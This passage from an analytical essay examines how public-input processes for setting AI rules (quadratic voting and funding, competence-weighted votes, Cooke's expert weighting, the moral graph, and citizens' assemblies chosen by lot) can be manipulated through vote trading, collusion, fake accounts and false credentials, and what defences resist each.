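After agreeing to the trade, Ana could still spend all 100 credits on accessibility. Her rule would get ten votes from her and 7.1 from Ben, or 17.1, compared with 14.1 if she kept her promise. Ben's rule would get only his own 7.1, fewer than the ten he could have cast alone. Ben has the same temptation. If each cares only about getting the most votes for their own rule, and neither can punish the other, both will cheat and each rule will get ten votes.

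This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each does better still by betraying the other. The temptation to betray weakens if they expect to vote together again, because a partner who cheats may find nobody to trade with next time. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend changing the voters often. Keeping the same panel for years would give its members time to build trust, but a developer that recruited new people for every vote would have to explain the subject from the beginning each time.

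Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They scored each attack by how much it changed the division of the money. When voters colluded, the scores were 0.013 to 0.018 under quadratic voting, 0.04 to 0.07 under a rule that used the median vote, and 0.4 to 0.5 under one that used the mean. When projects organized their supporters, the scores were above 9,000 under the mean and median rules and mostly close to zero under quadratic voting.

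The researchers conclude that quadratic voting resists manipulation best, but the simulation supports that less strongly than the scores suggest. The attackers' strategy varied with the voting rule. Under quadratic voting they split their tokens between two projects, while under the other two rules they gave nearly all their tokens to one project and very few to each of the rest. The score also measures how much the overall result changed, not how much the colluders gained. Two voters out of 133 could each get 41% more votes for a favorite project while barely changing the overall result.

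### Collusion when money is at stake

Quadratic funding has the same weakness, and colluders there can make money. Buterin and colleagues distinguish collusion among participants with similar goals from collusion in which an outsider or the recipient of the money pays participants to donate. The first kind is harder to sustain. In their example of a sham project with 100 donors, each donor does better by secretly keeping her $1,000.

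She gains by cheating because the pool in that example pays only a tenth of the full match. If it paid the full match, her donation would add $1,990 to her share, and she would have no reason to hold it back. A pool that pays more of the match therefore gives colluders more to steal and makes it easier for them to trust one another.

An organizer who pays the donors can avoid the problem even with a small pool. Suppose she promises each of 100 people $1,100 for donating $1,000 to her project, and pays once she has seen the donation. She spends $110,000 and the project collects about $1 million. Each donor makes $100, but only by keeping to the agreement. The scheme works only if the organizer can see who gave what.

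*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) examines a less obvious form of collusion, in which people who run projects donate to one another's. Suppose two founders have $100 each and the pool pays the full match. If each founder gives the whole $100 to her own project, each project receives $100 and neither founder gains anything. If both split their money evenly between the two projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200, and each founder gains $100. The table shows what one founder gains or loses, depending on what the other does.

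| | The other founder splits her money | The other founder backs only her own project |
|---|---|---|
| Split the money | +$100 | −$50 |
| Back only your own project | +$191 | $0 |

In a single round, each founder does better by backing only her own project, whatever the other does. But funding platforms usually hold repeated rounds. Pasquini shows that founders who don't know which round will be the last can keep cooperating out of self-interest, since each can punish the other for cheating by withdrawing support in later rounds.

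Larger groups can survive a lot of cheating. If 25 founders agree to spread their money over all 25 projects and the pool pays the full match, a founder who keeps her promise gets her money back if only five of the 25 donate to her project as agreed. If the pool can pay only a twentieth of the match, she needs about 15.

Pasquini then looked at two rounds held in late 2020 by Gitcoin Grants, a platform that uses quadratic funding to support open-source software for Ethereum. At least 20% of the donations that project team members made to other projects were reciprocated. He treats this as a minimum because the data may not show every link between a person and a project.

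The figure is consistent with collusion, but also with a small community of programmers who admire one another's work. One person interviewed for *Fair Decisions through Plurality* said that a project with lots of friends could "slightly farm the mechanism" by having its supporters donate in every round. Another called the process a popularity contest in which donors, lacking time to read every description, pick the names they know. A well-liked project can therefore benefit in the same way as a colluding one, even if its supporters never agreed to coordinate.

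### Weyl's reply

In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) defended his view that collusion does little harm in large electorates. He analyzed a single yes-or-no decision in which people buy votes with money and the proceeds go back to the other voters. He assumed that the colluders all want the same outcome, know one another's stakes and act for the good of their group. To be cautious, he also assumed that they have the most extreme stakes of anyone on their side.

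Such people gain by colluding because each member's votes also help the others. A voter acting alone ignores that benefit, but a group of ten takes it into account and buys ten times as many votes as its members would have bought separately. The group also pays less than one person would for the same number of votes. If the cost in dollars is the square of the number of votes, one person pays $1 million for 1,000 votes, while ten people who buy 100 each pay $100,000 in total.

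Weyl used California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage to estimate the threat. Three to seven colluders could be enough to do serious damage in a state of tens of millions if nobody else suspects anything and they never betray one another. He concedes that this is hardly better than the older Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each voter for the harm her vote does to everyone else and which two colluders can defeat.

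Weyl's defense of quadratic voting relies on two restraints on collusion. The first is that colluders may buy fewer votes than they promised. When the two sides are evenly matched, every colluder would be better off doing so. Cheating is less tempting when one side is well ahead, because once the other colluders have bought most of the votes they need, the last few can decide the result and are worth buying. Even so, Weyl estimated that a group in the California example would need nearly 100 members before none of them had a reason to back out. The second restraint is detection. Weyl argued that the authorities might well notice a group of that size, since its members would all be wealthy and opinionated. He suggested making collusion illegal and rewarding informers.

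The public's reaction also restrains collusion. If voters expect a group of extremists to try to buy the result, they will think a close vote more likely and buy more votes themselves, which raises the price of winning. Weyl estimated that if the 100 strongest opponents of gay marriage colluded, the loss of efficiency would be about 0.5%, compared with 0.058% without collusion. It would take roughly 1,000 colluders to do significant harm.

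He made similar estimates for one person who poses as many.

| In the California example | Colluders needed | Identities one person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects it | 3 to 7 | 12 to 24 |
| Nobody expects it, and no colluder has a reason to back out | Nearly 100 | Does not apply |
| The public expects it | About 1,000 | Hundreds of thousands |

Weyl calls his methods heuristic and says he has not rigorously proved any of the results, though he is at least 90% confident in the general claims about collusion and fraud. The restraint on cheating also depends on a few people having far larger stakes than everyone else. He finds that if there is an upper limit to how much anyone cares, this restraint protects quadratic voting no better than it protects the older methods.

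The size of the electorate matters even more for a developer. In Weyl's formulas, with the distribution of stakes he uses for California, the size of the group that can hold together grows with the fifth root of the population, and the size of the group that can overcome an alert public grows with the population to the power of two-fifths. With only 1,000 participants, the first group shrinks from "nearly 100" people to about a dozen, and the second from 1,000 to about 15 to 20. For one person posing as many, the number of identities falls from hundreds of thousands to about 100. These formulas describe large populations, so the small numbers are only a rough guide. But a dozen people can fit in one group chat, so the argument that somebody would notice them is much weaker.

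### What changes when credits are free

A public-input process would probably give everyone equal credits, which removes the kind of collusion that Weyl analyzed. In his analysis, colluders want the same outcome and gain by buying more votes than they would have bought alone. People with free credits have no reason to save them, so like-minded voters already spend everything and cannot increase their total by coordinating. A fixed budget also prevents a few rich extremists from buying the result. Seven people with 100 credits each can cast at most 70 votes on a rule, which is enough to change the result only if the vote is close.

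But Weyl's model has only one question, while a vote with free credits needs several, which lets people trade as Ana and Ben did. An organizer therefore can't use his numbers to estimate how large a trading bloc would have to be. In the earlier example with 25 rules, winning three of them took 300 people out of 1,000, which is many more than a dozen but well short of a majority.

The public can still react to a bloc, though less freely, because voters cannot buy more votes and have to take credits away from other rules. In that example, the 700 opponents could defeat the bloc by 2,100 votes to 1,732 if each spent nine credits instead of four on each of the three rules, or only 15 more of their 100 credits. But they would have to know beforehand which rules the bloc had chosen, and most of them would have to care enough to respond. A bloc could also spread a false rumor about its targets to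 draw credits away from the real ones.

Colluders are also harder to spot when everyone has the same budget. Weyl expected extremists to stand out by their wealth and large purchases, but with equal budgets, a member of a trading bloc looks like someone who happens to care about three rules.

Of the checks on collusion, the colluders' temptation to cheat on their agreement survives best. It should be strong among strangers who vote once and cannot check one another's ballots, which is why many proposals depend on secret voting. It is weaker among members of a trade association or a religious congregation, who will meet again and may keep a promise simply because they made it. A developer could reward informers, as Weyl suggests, but it could not fine or jail anyone on its own authority. The worst it could do to most colluders is throw out their votes and exclude them next time.

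### Coalition politics or abuse?

Some people don't think a trade like Ana and Ben's is wrong. Groups with different priorities have always supported one another's causes, and most legislation depends on it. Everyone in such a deal is real, and nobody is bribed or threatened. A rule that encourages disabled users and musicians to listen to each other and find something they can both support might be better than one that keeps them apart.

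Trading can also correct a mistake. In the example with three groups of 100, suppose each member gains 20 points if her own group's rule passes, and everyone outside the group loses one point. For each rule, its supporters then gain 2,000 points in total and the other 900 people lose 900. All three rules should pass if the aim is the greatest total benefit, but quadratic voting defeats them unless the groups trade.

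Now suppose each member gains only five points. Each rule then gives its supporters 500 points in total and still takes 900 from everyone else, so all three should fail. The groups would trade votes anyway, because each member gains five points from her own rule and loses two from the others. They would cast the same votes as before, and all three rules would pass, leaving the 700 people outside the deal worse off. An organizer cannot tell from the vote totals which of the two cases she is looking at.

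The case against trading votes is that the number a person casts is supposed to reflect how much she cares. When Ben puts 7.1 votes on accessibility as part of a trade, he reports a concern he doesn't have. If Ana instead persuaded him that the rule matters, his votes would reflect what he thinks, and an organizer should be glad to have them.

Trading also favors people who are already organized. Members of an association can find partners and hold one another to a deal, but a million scattered users with the same complaint cannot. Buterin and colleagues see a paradox in quadratic funding. It is supposed to help communities form around things they value, but it works properly only if donors do not already have strong ties that let them coordinate.

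Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "collusion" for very different behavior. *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021), a review of a later round on the platform, opens with a note that it uses terms such as "collusion" and "bribe" for analysis, not as moral criticism of anyone. In that technical sense, two friends who back each other's projects are colluding because they have got around the rising price of votes, but they may have done nothing dishonest, and whether anyone should stop them remains an open question.

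For AI developers, the answer depends on how they will use the result. OpenAI's collective alignment survey and Anthropic's public constitution both tried to find out what people thought a model should do. Vote trading spoils that evidence because it makes people appear to hold views they don't. If a developer instead promised to adopt whatever rules won, the process would be closer to a legislature, and open coalitions would be much easier to defend. Paying for votes would be hard to defend in either case, since a person with enough money could get her way without persuading anyone or giving up anything else she wanted from the vote.

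## The case for giving experts or wiser answers more weight

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people whether patients would make fewer dangerous mistakes if a chatbot refused to give exact drug doses. A few are pharmacists who have seen what patients do with such information, and most of the others are guessing. If each person gets one vote, the people who are guessing decide the result. Quadratic voting doesn't help, because someone can care a lot about the question and know nothing about it.

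Supporters of competence weighting want a vote to count for more when the voter is more likely to be right. This would also make fake accounts less useful to an attacker. If guesses carry no weight, someone who knows nothing about medicine gains nothing by voting on a medical question from a thousand fake accounts. Paying a thousand real people who know as little wouldn't help either.

### The best weights for a question of fact

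Nitzan and Paroush worked out how much more the pharmacists should count in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, voters decide independently, and each has a known probability p of being right. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out, the group is most likely to decide correctly if each vote has the weight

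w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the greater total weight wins. With natural logarithms, an expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, because the group does best by taking her vote as a reason to do the opposite.

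The formula uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. If the expert votes yes, the odds in favor of yes are 9 to 1. Each voter with accuracy 0.6 who votes no multiplies the odds in favor of no by 1.5. Five such votes multiply them by 7.6, so the group should still follow the expert, though the chance that she is right falls to 54%. Six multiply them by 11.4, so the group should overrule her.

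The expert alone would be right 90% of the time. The table shows how often a group with one such expert would be right.

| Group | One person, one vote | Competence weights |
|---|---|---|
| The expert and 6 voters at 0.6 | 79% | 90% |
| The expert and 20 voters at 0.6 | 86% | 92% |

When votes are weighted by competence, twenty less informed voters improve on the expert's judgment, because they can outvote her when most of them agree that she is wrong. With equal votes, the same twenty make the decision worse than if she had made it alone.

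The result depends on the voters being independent, and fake accounts are not. Six accounts run by one person provide only one person's evidence, but they overrule the expert if the organizers give each the weight of a voter with a competence of 0.6. At that weight, the 41 fake accounts that could reverse a close vote when everyone has equal weight would outvote seven such experts. Competence weights therefore protect a process only if newcomers start with a weight of zero and have to earn more.

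Real experts can also lack independence, for example if five doctors all relied on the same flawed study. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman derive the same weights for independent voters, then examine what changes when voters' choices depend on one another.

Organizers also rarely know anyone's p, so they estimate it from past answers. If the test is short, an attacker with many accounts has a good chance of getting some through by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about 11 will get at least nine right and look like experts. On a test of twenty questions, only about one account in 5,000 would get 18 or more right by guessing.

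### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a more demanding test in the late 1980s. Organizers have since used his method, the Classical Model, to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, food-borne diseases and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.

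One study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low figure they thought had a 5% chance of being too high, and a high figure they thought had a 5% chance of being too low. The right answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but when the organizers combined the experts' full ranges, the middle of the combined range was close to 200.

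Each expert then gets two scores. The first, for statistical accuracy, depends on how often the right answers fall inside her ranges. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 90% of the answers should fall between her low and high figures, split evenly around her middle estimate. The second, for informativeness, is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. She therefore cannot earn much weight with uselessly wide ranges or with narrow ranges that usually miss.

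Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. A standard statistical test rejected the stated probabilities of about three-quarters of the experts. The researchers weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's questions and tested the weights on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equal-weight one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its ranges were narrower, though its statistical accuracy was somewhat lower.

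Earlier results were less consistent. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports an advantage in 26 of 33 studies. It also describes a check by Clemen that found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant, and a later analysis by Lin and Cheng that found no significant difference.

The choice of score may also have favored the method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an early comparison judged Cooke's weights by his own formula, on the same questions used to set them. The newer comparisons hold back some questions but still use his formula. The best answer to this objection is a finding by Eggstaff and colleagues, reported by Colson and Cooke. On questions held back from the older studies, the weighted middle estimate was closer to the right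 answer than the equal-weight one 74% of the time.

Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for ranges. In the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging the experts' middle estimates was 1.46 times the error from combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining those ranges with Cooke's weights. Compared with equal weights, Cooke's weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that adding experts makes averages of single estimates worse but helps when the experts give probabilities.

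The weights can also be unfair to good experts. If many test questions concern the same unusual year, an expert who was surprised by that year will miss all of those questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts who judged their uncertainty perfectly. When the questions were related, up to 68% of these experts failed a test that only 5% should fail.

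With this method, organizers don't have to trust people's titles. In the magazine Resources, Cooke wrote that good forecasting is not correlated with citations or status. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, a study of when surgeons should not operate, tested nine participants. Only two, both surgeons still in training, scored well, and together they received 93% of the weight. That may have been the right way to estimate the risk of death, but anyone who bribed those two could have controlled nearly the whole result.

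A competence test also doesn't show how many people took it. A pharmacist with 100 accounts could pass 100 times, and each account would deserve its weight if it were the only one. The studies that support Cooke's method don't address this problem, because they used small panels that the organizers had chosen. Competence tests defend well against ignorant fake voters, but organizers would still have to check identities to guard against a knowledgeable attacker.

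### Why values have no answer key

Researchers could find out whether refusing to give dosage information prevents mistakes, although it might take years. Suppose they find it prevents a few serious mistakes but annoys millions of people who would have used the information safely. Two pharmacists could accept these findings and still disagree about the rule, because one gives more weight to safety and the other to people's freedom to decide.

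Nitzan and Paroush's abstract limits the problem to people "with identical objectives", such as managers who all want their company to succeed. Participants who disagree about values do not share an objective, so there is no p to put in the formula. An organizer could not write test questions for Cooke's method either, since nobody could say which answers were correct.

The obvious ways to decide whose answers get more weight have serious problems. If organizers scored people by how often they agreed with the majority, they would penalize anyone who noticed something others had missed, and an attacker with enough accounts could decide which answers counted as right. If they scored people on factual knowledge, chemists would get extra influence over how much inconvenience to students is acceptable in return for safety, even though that is not a question about chemistry.

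A better approach is to use competence weights only for the factual part of a decision. Experts could estimate how many mistakes a rule would prevent and how many harmless requests it would block, and participants could vote after seeing these estimates. This would also reduce the problem Liang found with better-informed voters, who can win by using what they know without sharing it. But someone would still have to decide which effects the experts should estimate, and a rule can look much better or worse depending on that choice.

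### How the moral graph ranks values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find wiser answers to questions about values without deciding beforehand who is wise. They developed their method at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization, with a grant from OpenAI. They argue that voting pulls results toward the average opinion, while choosing experts in advance keeps organizers from finding expertise they didn't expect.

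A participant first chooses a difficult request that a chatbot might receive. The trial used three, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks what the participant thinks a good response should take into account. If she gives a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about her own past choices and what she paid attention to when making them.

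The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of real interest and opportunities to guide someone toward what they love. The system compares each new card with the existing ones and merges those that express the same value.

GPT-4 then writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. In the homework example, a parent who cared about discipline might realize that she wanted her son to feel a sense of achievement, and that encouraging his curiosity would work better. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. The researchers define "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter.

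If a majority agree, the system adds a link from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and links make up the "moral graph". The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A value ranks higher when more values link to it, especially if those values rank high themselves. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, some of the support for B also goes to C, even if nobody compared A with C.

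For the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and matched them to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% of all participants completed a values card. Together, the participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. The researchers then showed participants where their value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair.

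The best evidence that the ranking can find expertise comes from the abortion question. In 60 of the conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they simply counted votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and even among those participants only 22% had expressed it.

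The interviews may also distort what people mean. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder, and the chatbot gave her a card about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people of other faiths to follow theirs, and accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, but the card did not include that restriction.

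### Could fake participants push up a value?

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* claims that moral graphs have advantages in "robustness to conflict and manipulation". Klingefjord and colleagues define robustness as making it hard for a resourceful outsider to influence the result. They argue that people find it hard to fake a value they have never used in their own choices, because the interviewer asks what they paid attention to.

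As evidence, the researchers asked a language model to rate how ideological each participant's first message was. They compared the ratings with participants' answers to a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and found no correlation. This suggests that people who arrive with slogans can leave satisfied, but it provides little evidence about whether an outsider could change the ranking. The researchers limit their claim to well-meaning participants and leave hackers and sophisticated bad actors for later work.

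No published experiment appears to have tested the moral graph against invented participants who endorse one another's values. There is good reason to worry about such an attack, because *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) reports that the original PageRank has no defense against fake identities that link to the attacker. *MeritRank* (2022), which proposes a more resistant method, finds that attackers gain most by creating loops of fake identities that endorse one another.

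In PageRank, every value starts with the same small score and, with a common setting, passes 85% of its score along its links. If five values with no incoming links each link only to the same honest value, that value ends up with 5.25 times the starting score. Two fake values that link only to each other each reach about 6.7 times the starting score without any outside support. If 20 fake values link only to an attacker's favorite, the favorite reaches 18 times the starting score.

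Some features of the trial would make this harder. The researchers ignored the links in the one small loop they found. Merging similar cards would prevent an attacker from submitting the same value 20 times, so she would have to invent 20 different ones. She also could not create links directly, because GPT-4 chose which values to compare, and each link needed a majority.

But few people judged each link. If 500 participants each read three stories, they made 1,500 judgments, so the 100 links in the final graph had an average of 15 votes at most. If nine people approved a link and six rejected it, three fake participants could remove it by voting no. The stories participants saw also depended on the values they had expressed, so an attacker could have her accounts express similar values to make them more likely to vote on the links she cared about.

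Organizers could make the ranking harder to manipulate by starting it from a few participants or values they already trust, so that a group of fake identities that only endorse one another would get no score. MeritRank's analysis shows that even these methods can fail if attackers obtain some links from real participants. Organizers would also have to choose whom to trust first, a decision Klingefjord and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

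### Appointed reviewers and automatic scores

Programs that fund free software provide a real example of an attack on a ranking like PageRank. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) compares the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government program that uses appointed reviewers, to tea, a cryptocurrency project that uses an automatic score.

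The Sovereign Tech Fund had €17 million to spend in 2024. Applicants answer 12 main questions about why their software matters and what they would do with the money. The fund's technologists examine the application, and outside experts review it before the final decision. The process can take six months, and the fund pays successful applicants only as they complete the agreed work.

In the tea project, programmers register a software package, and a score called teaRank determines their share of the rewards. The score is a version of PageRank in which a package ranks higher when other important packages depend on it. The project's developers expected people to create fake packages to raise their scores, so they set secret limits on how many packages could depend on a single package and how long chains of dependencies could be.

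People created fake packages anyway. Swierzy and colleagues estimated that npm, a public library of JavaScript software, contained 71,710 of them, or about 2% of its listings. They checked 100 by hand and found no mistakes. Most of the highest-scoring projects in tea's test version had disappeared from npm or had a security notice in their place. The attackers did this even though tea's tokens could not yet be exchanged for money.

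A human reviewer might have noticed that some of these packages had thousands of others depending on them but fewer than ten downloads a week. Developers could add this check to an automatic score, but programs that inflate download counts already exist. Attackers can keep adjusting their fakes until they pass the automatic checks, but this is harder with a reviewer who may ask a different question each time.

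The evidence for the Sovereign Tech Fund is weaker than the evidence against tea, because Swierzy and colleagues did not submit fake applications to the fund. They concluded that fraud was unlikely if the reviews were thorough, since an attacker would have to forge years of consistent history, convince several people and then do the work before being paid. That is plausible, but the fund publishes few details of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are.

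A developer could use reviewers in a similar way without letting them decide which values are better. If a proposed rule suddenly became popular, reviewers could check whether the participants behind it were real, while everyone's vote on the rule still counted equally. This would use the reviewers' skill at detecting fraud and give them less power to impose their own opinions.

### How an attacker could gain an expert's influence

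The simplest way to get extra weight is to lie about one's qualifications. Organizers can check a pharmacist's license with the authority that issued it, but they cannot easily check whether someone has lived with a disability or considered an abortion, and these experiences may matter more for a question about values. An attacker could also use a real expert's name. The Sovereign Tech Fund's payments discourage this, because an impostor who doesn't control the software cannot complete the work. A process that only collects opinions lacks this safeguard, so organizers would need to contact experts through their employers or professional bodies.

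A more patient attacker could earn a good reputation honestly and then misuse it. Suppose she has been right on 90 of 100 factual questions, mostly ones that don't matter to her, and has a weight of 2.20. If she then gives a false answer on the question she cares about, her record falls to 90 out of 101 and her weight only to 2.10. If nobody ever learns the right answer, her weight doesn't fall at all. Organizers could limit how much weight anyone can use on one question, or keep the questions secret until the experts have been chosen. The attack still takes years of good work, but a company with a lot at stake might think it worthwhile.

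An expert may also have a financial interest in the answer, since many of the people who know most about language models work for the companies that sell them. Test questions would not reveal the problem, because an engineer has no reason to lie about how many beef samples contained Salmonella. She might lie only when her answer could affect her employer's profits, and those answers are the hardest to check. Colson and Cooke point out that organizers rarely learn the right answers to the questions they needed experts for. A developer could require experts to disclose their interests and exclude them from some questions, but with a small panel, this might leave nobody who understands the subject.

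An attacker who influences whoever appoints the experts can fill the panel with honest, well-qualified people who already agree with her. In Cooke's method, she could influence the choice of test questions. Calleo notes that critics have found the weights sensitive to that choice. In the moral graph, she could change the instructions for writing the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway participants.

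In public input on AI, the developer is most likely to appoint the experts. OpenAI helped pick the teams for its grant program, which was reasonable for research. But if it also helped choose the experts who decided how ChatGPT should behave, it could influence the result without changing any votes.

Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others at different stages of development, but they want the public to decide how much, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. This would make it harder for a developer to give its allies extra weight. But the council would depend on its advisers to explain the choices, so a developer that picked the advisers could still influence the weights.

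## The case for choosing participants by lot

Fake accounts, vote trades and false credentials all help people who have already decided to take part. If the organizers choose the participants at random, determination helps an attacker much less. Even if she recruits 1,000 accomplices, she can't get them into a meeting that admits only people who received an invitation letter.

Selection by lot, or sortition, is best known from citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people spend several days hearing from speakers and discussing a question, then write recommendations. According to a16z crypto's *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition*, a panel drawn by lot is likely to resemble the population, gives everyone eligible an equal opportunity, and resists subversion by both organizers and participants.

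Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's grant program, is a leading advocate of using assemblies for AI. Landemore (2023) argued that new government agencies might help, but that the world should also plan for global, democratic ways to govern AI. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made the case for a global assembly by comparing AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would prefer a shared slowdown to a risky race, but would slow down only if it trusted its rivals to do the same. That trust requires inspections and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators engaged by the companies, who judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of both companies and governments could.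 An assembly with that much influence would also give people a strong incentive to rig it.

### Letters first, then a draw

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, describe the usual way to choose a panel by lot. Organizers invite a random sample of the population, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A computer then draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education.

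The quotas are needed because some groups volunteer more than others. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a climate assembly of 100 in a place where 18% of people are not very concerned about climate change. If only 5% of a pool of 1,000 volunteers feel that way, a plain lottery would seat about five of them. To seat 18, the organizers have to give each of those 50 volunteers a 36% chance of selection and everyone else about 9%.

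Several assemblies on AI have used a version of this procedure. For one in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered a questionnaire, 177 of them offered to attend all four days, and the organizers drew 40. The members wrote 20 proposals, including one for a federal AI office.

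The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia invited 5,000 residents to an assembly on AI and digital technology in old age. Of these, 376 applied and 78 got seats, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. They met on eight days between April and June 2026. The state parliament is to debate their recommendations, including a chatbot that helps people apply for care, before they go to a committee.

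In Snohomish County, Washington, a program called Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and assembled a group of 40 residents, most of whom took part, Barrett and Greene report. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* puts the number who met at 29. They spent about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. Some arrived wanting it to use none, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The group still approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county council had promised beforehand to respond, and in July Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reported that it had recognized the work. It is still up to the council whether to adopt any of the recommendations.

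An earlier panel of 60 Belgians met from February to April 2024 and sent the European Union nine key messages about AI, according to the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

All four groups could only advise, and none wrote rules for a developer's models. They are good evidence that ordinary people will spend days on AI and agree on something. Nobody had much to gain by rigging them, so they are poor evidence about attacks.

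### How far an attacker gets

Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the names on a list, and the organizers draw a panel of 100 from it. If everyone on the list is equally likely to accept, she can expect about five seats. Her chance of getting ten or more is about 3%, and her chance of a majority is practically zero.

Suppose sign-up is open and an attacker adds 1,000 fake names to 1,000 genuine ones. She then controls half the pool, so a random draw for a 100-seat panel gives her about 50 seats. Drawing lots from an open pool therefore does nothing to stop her. The organizers can protect the panel by inviting people she had no part in choosing.

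Some lists are harder to infiltrate than others. Controlling 5% of a list of all adults in a country with 10 million of them would take 500,000 people. If an attacker had 1,000 accomplices there, the chance that even one would be among 5,000 people invited is only about 40%. But if a developer drew names from its own user accounts, the attacker could open thousands of accounts before the draw. A commercial survey panel is somewhere in between, and its value depends partly on whether the company can detect language models answering its surveys.

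The estimate of five seats has a serious weakness, because the attacker's people would all accept the invitation and most other people throw the letter away. The table shows what happens if the attacker controls 250 of 5,000 invited people, all 250 accept, and the organizers then hold a plain lottery.

| Share of the other 4,750 who accept | Attacker's seats out of 100 (about) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
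| 50% | 10 |
| 7.5%, as in North Rhine-Westphalia | 41 |
| 2.5%, as in Switzerland | 68 |

A low acceptance rate hardly matters when members are drawn from a national address register, because nobody controls 5% of the population, but it could give an attacker control of a panel drawn from a list of user accounts. A developer that can't use an official register would need a much higher acceptance rate than these assemblies achieved, which it might get by paying members well.

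Low acceptance also skews a panel when nobody is attacking it. In Switzerland, 44.0% of all respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49.2% of those willing to attend. People on the political right made up 11.2% of all respondents but 6.8% of those willing to attend. The EPFL AI Center blamed the low response partly on short deadlines and a technical subject. Its draw lowered the university-educated share to 37.5%, below the share among all respondents, but only slightly reduced the political gap.

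Assembling a cross-section of 40 people "takes a surprising amount of work," according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Besides mailing letters, Civic Genius delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people who might not have a permanent address. This probably made the group more representative, but it also gave whoever passed those letters on some say in who got them.

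### Volunteers who misstate who they are

Quotas limit an attacker whose accomplices all belong to the same demographic group. If they are all young men, they can't take more than the seats reserved for young men unless they lie about their age or sex.

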